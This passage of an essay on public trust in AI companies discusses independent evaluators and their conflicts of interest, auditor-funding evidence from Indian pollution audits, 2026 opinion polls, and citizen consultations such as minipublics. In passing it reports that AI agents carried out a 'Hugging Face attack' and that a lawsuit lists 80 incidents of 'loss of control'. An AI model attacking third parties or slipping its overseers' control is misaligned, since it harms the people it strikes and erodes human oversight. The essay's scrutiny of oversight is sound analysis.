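Sceptics object that the evaluators belong to the elite they are supposed to check, and the two groups do overlap. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who had earlier worked at OpenAI. METR's founder also came from OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, used to work for Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety donor that has given Redwood Research millions of dollars.

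These connections could make an evaluator too quick to see signs of catastrophe, or too lenient with a company whose permission she needs, and there is no reason to assume these biases cancel out. METR's findings have at least not all been alarming. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methods behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

Goldman's reasoning about experts who echo one another implies that an evaluator who shares Anthropic's assumptions adds very little if she reads only its summary. She can add a good deal if she runs her own tests on the model, because the results may conflict with those assumptions. Access to the evidence can therefore partly make up for shared assumptions, which matter more when the evaluation's scope is narrow.

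The usual reply is that few other people can do the job. According to an August 2026 commentary in Fortune, most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. A rule excluding everyone who had worked for an AI company, or taken money from a donor worried about AI, would exclude many of the people able to spot a misleading test. Anthropic has also turned to the consultancy Accenture, which comes from a different social circle but has a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

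Qualified evaluators are scarce, which is a good reason to accept some with industry connections for now, but not to let the companies decide who the evaluators are, what they examine and what they publish. CNBC reports critics' complaint that AI companies and their business partners are writing the rules. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is an example. Its advice may be sound, but it sets out how others should evaluate AI models, and OpenAI's own models are among those being evaluated.

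The most obvious thing to change is how evaluators are funded. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 policy proposals, Anthropic said governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding, but it did not settle who would distribute the money. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in a company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the first part, but an organisation that can't work without access from a company is operationally dependent on it in the ordinary sense.

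METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose limits on access. Private interviews matter more since OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an assessor.

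The best evidence for having a public body assign and pay evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues report an experiment with industrial plants there. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less.

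The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from separate payment alone. A reading of chimney smoke is also easier to recheck than a judgement about a model's intentions. Still, the same kind of auditors behaved very differently under different rules, which suggests that AI evaluators' terms of employment may matter more than their social circle. Duflo and colleagues provided evidence about the auditors' trustworthiness, but did not ask whether people living near the plants trusted them more.

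### Did the disclosures change opinion?

AI companies made an unusual number of admissions in the summer of 2026. OpenAI conceded that some early signs of the Hugging Face attack could have prompted a faster response, and it paused some of its training. Anthropic also reported incidents, but told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI's disclosures did not settle the matter. In November, California's attorney general sued the company and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

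Few pollsters repeated the same question before and after these events, and those who did asked mostly about AI, not about the companies or their overseers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. The Reuters/Ipsos polls showed only a slight rise in pessimism, which could be due to chance.

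The largest shift was in the other direction. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that in a survey on 1–5 October, 46 per cent viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month earlier. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance could easily explain the 4-point rise in favourable views, but less easily the 6-point fall in unfavourable ones.

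The effect of the companies' promises of outside evaluation that month cannot be separated from the effects of other events. The same few weeks brought Coxon's warning, the industry leaders' call for a slowdown, OpenAI's pause in training and the president's accord. People may also have found a new AI product useful. Everyone in the country was exposed to all of this at once, so there is no group that heard only about the evaluators, and no group that missed the news entirely to compare against.

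Even a clean result would be ambiguous. Some people would take an admission as a sign that the company is honest, while others would learn from it for the first time that the company's agents had attacked somebody. Both effects could be large and still cancel out, leaving the average unchanged. Favourable views of AI are also a poor measure of trust in OpenAI, and an even poorer measure of trust in METR.

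### Asking the citizens

Outside evaluators address doubts about competence and honesty, but they do little for people who object that nobody consulted them. One response to that objection is the minipublic, a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. AI companies have borrowed the idea in versions that follow it more or less closely.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who resembled the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals online, contributing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The participants did not meet or deliberate, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to a minipublic.

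Anthropic turned the most widely accepted statements into a set of principles and trained an experimental model on them. About half overlapped with the principles the company had written itself. The experimental model did about as well on standard tests as one trained on the company's principles, and it showed less social bias. Participants had no power over the commercial product, though Anthropic later added one of the public principles, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for Claude.

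In October 2023, Meta held a forum with Stanford University on how chatbots should behave, including whether they should act like humans. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing materials, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. Stanford surveyed them before and after the forum, but Meta was free to ignore their answers.

While Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government convened 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends between February and April 2024. The panel gave the government recommendations on Europe's approach to AI. But the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in March, before the panel finished, so the recommendations came too late to influence it.

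Newer exercises have given the public slightly more visible influence. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers from its models, and changed some passages in the document that describes how the models should behave. The same year Stanford announced a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Oracle and PayPal. A forum shared by several companies is harder for any one of them to steer, but the companies still decide what to do with the advice.

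### Participants and everyone else

Taking part in deliberation can greatly change people's view of institutions. In 2019 James Fishkin and Larry Diamond of Stanford organised America in One Room, which brought more than 500 voters together near Dallas for a long weekend of political discussion. The share who thought American democracy was working well rose from 30 to 60 per cent. Some of that enthusiasm may have faded, since participants had just spent several days being listened to. No comparable result exists for trust in AI companies. Anthropic's exercise measured how the model behaved, but not participants' opinion of Anthropic afterwards.

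Effects on participants also can't move national opinion on their own. Meta's forum included roughly one in every 400,000 residents of the four countries. To affect trust more widely, a minipublic has to persuade people who hear only a sentence or two about it.

In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere had 3,102 people in Belgium read about a political decision made with or without a minipublic. Compared with people who read that politicians had decided alone, respondents expressed more political support when the government adopted all of the minipublic's recommendations and less when it rejected them.

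Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020) found that people in Northern Ireland were more inclined to accept a citizens' assembly when they thought of its members as people like themselves. A citizens' assembly may be able to offer this sense of likeness where AI experts cannot, since many Americans doubt that AI scientists share their values. This does not show that people want citizens to replace experts. In Pan's experiment, Facebook users rated a jury of users below a panel of experts. That result may not carry over to AI policy, because the jury ruled on individual posts, and most questions of AI policy involve values as well as facts.

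### Consultation without power

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, an American planning official, ranked kinds of participation by how much power citizens had. She put consultation on the fourth of eight rungs, in a group she called tokenism, because citizens may speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. The company exercises all belong near that rung, because the companies chose the questions and asked how a chatbot should talk, not whether to build a more powerful one or how quickly.

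A company can also gain from such an exercise by announcing that it consulted the public, even if it changes nothing. A sceptical reader can distinguish this from a sincere consultation only by looking for a decision that the consultation changed, and one new principle on disability rights is a small change.

The argument for keeping citizens' assemblies advisory is that a company may learn something useful from people it does not intend to obey, and that 60 citizens chosen by lot have no better claim than Anthropic's trustees to decide alone whether to release a new model, since neither group answers to voters. But a company could commit to answering an assembly's recommendations without being bound by them. In Belgium's German-speaking community, parliament must debate the recommendations of citizens' assemblies and give reasons if it rejects any. An AI company could promise to do the same,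 preferably before it knows what the citizens will recommend.

Citizens might be most useful in deciding what the experts investigate. OpenAI and the evaluators agreed on the seven questions, and OpenAI added the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. A panel of ordinary people could not have analysed 1,300 agent records, but without any knowledge of machine learning they could have insisted on asking whether the behaviour had happened before and whether the repairs would work.
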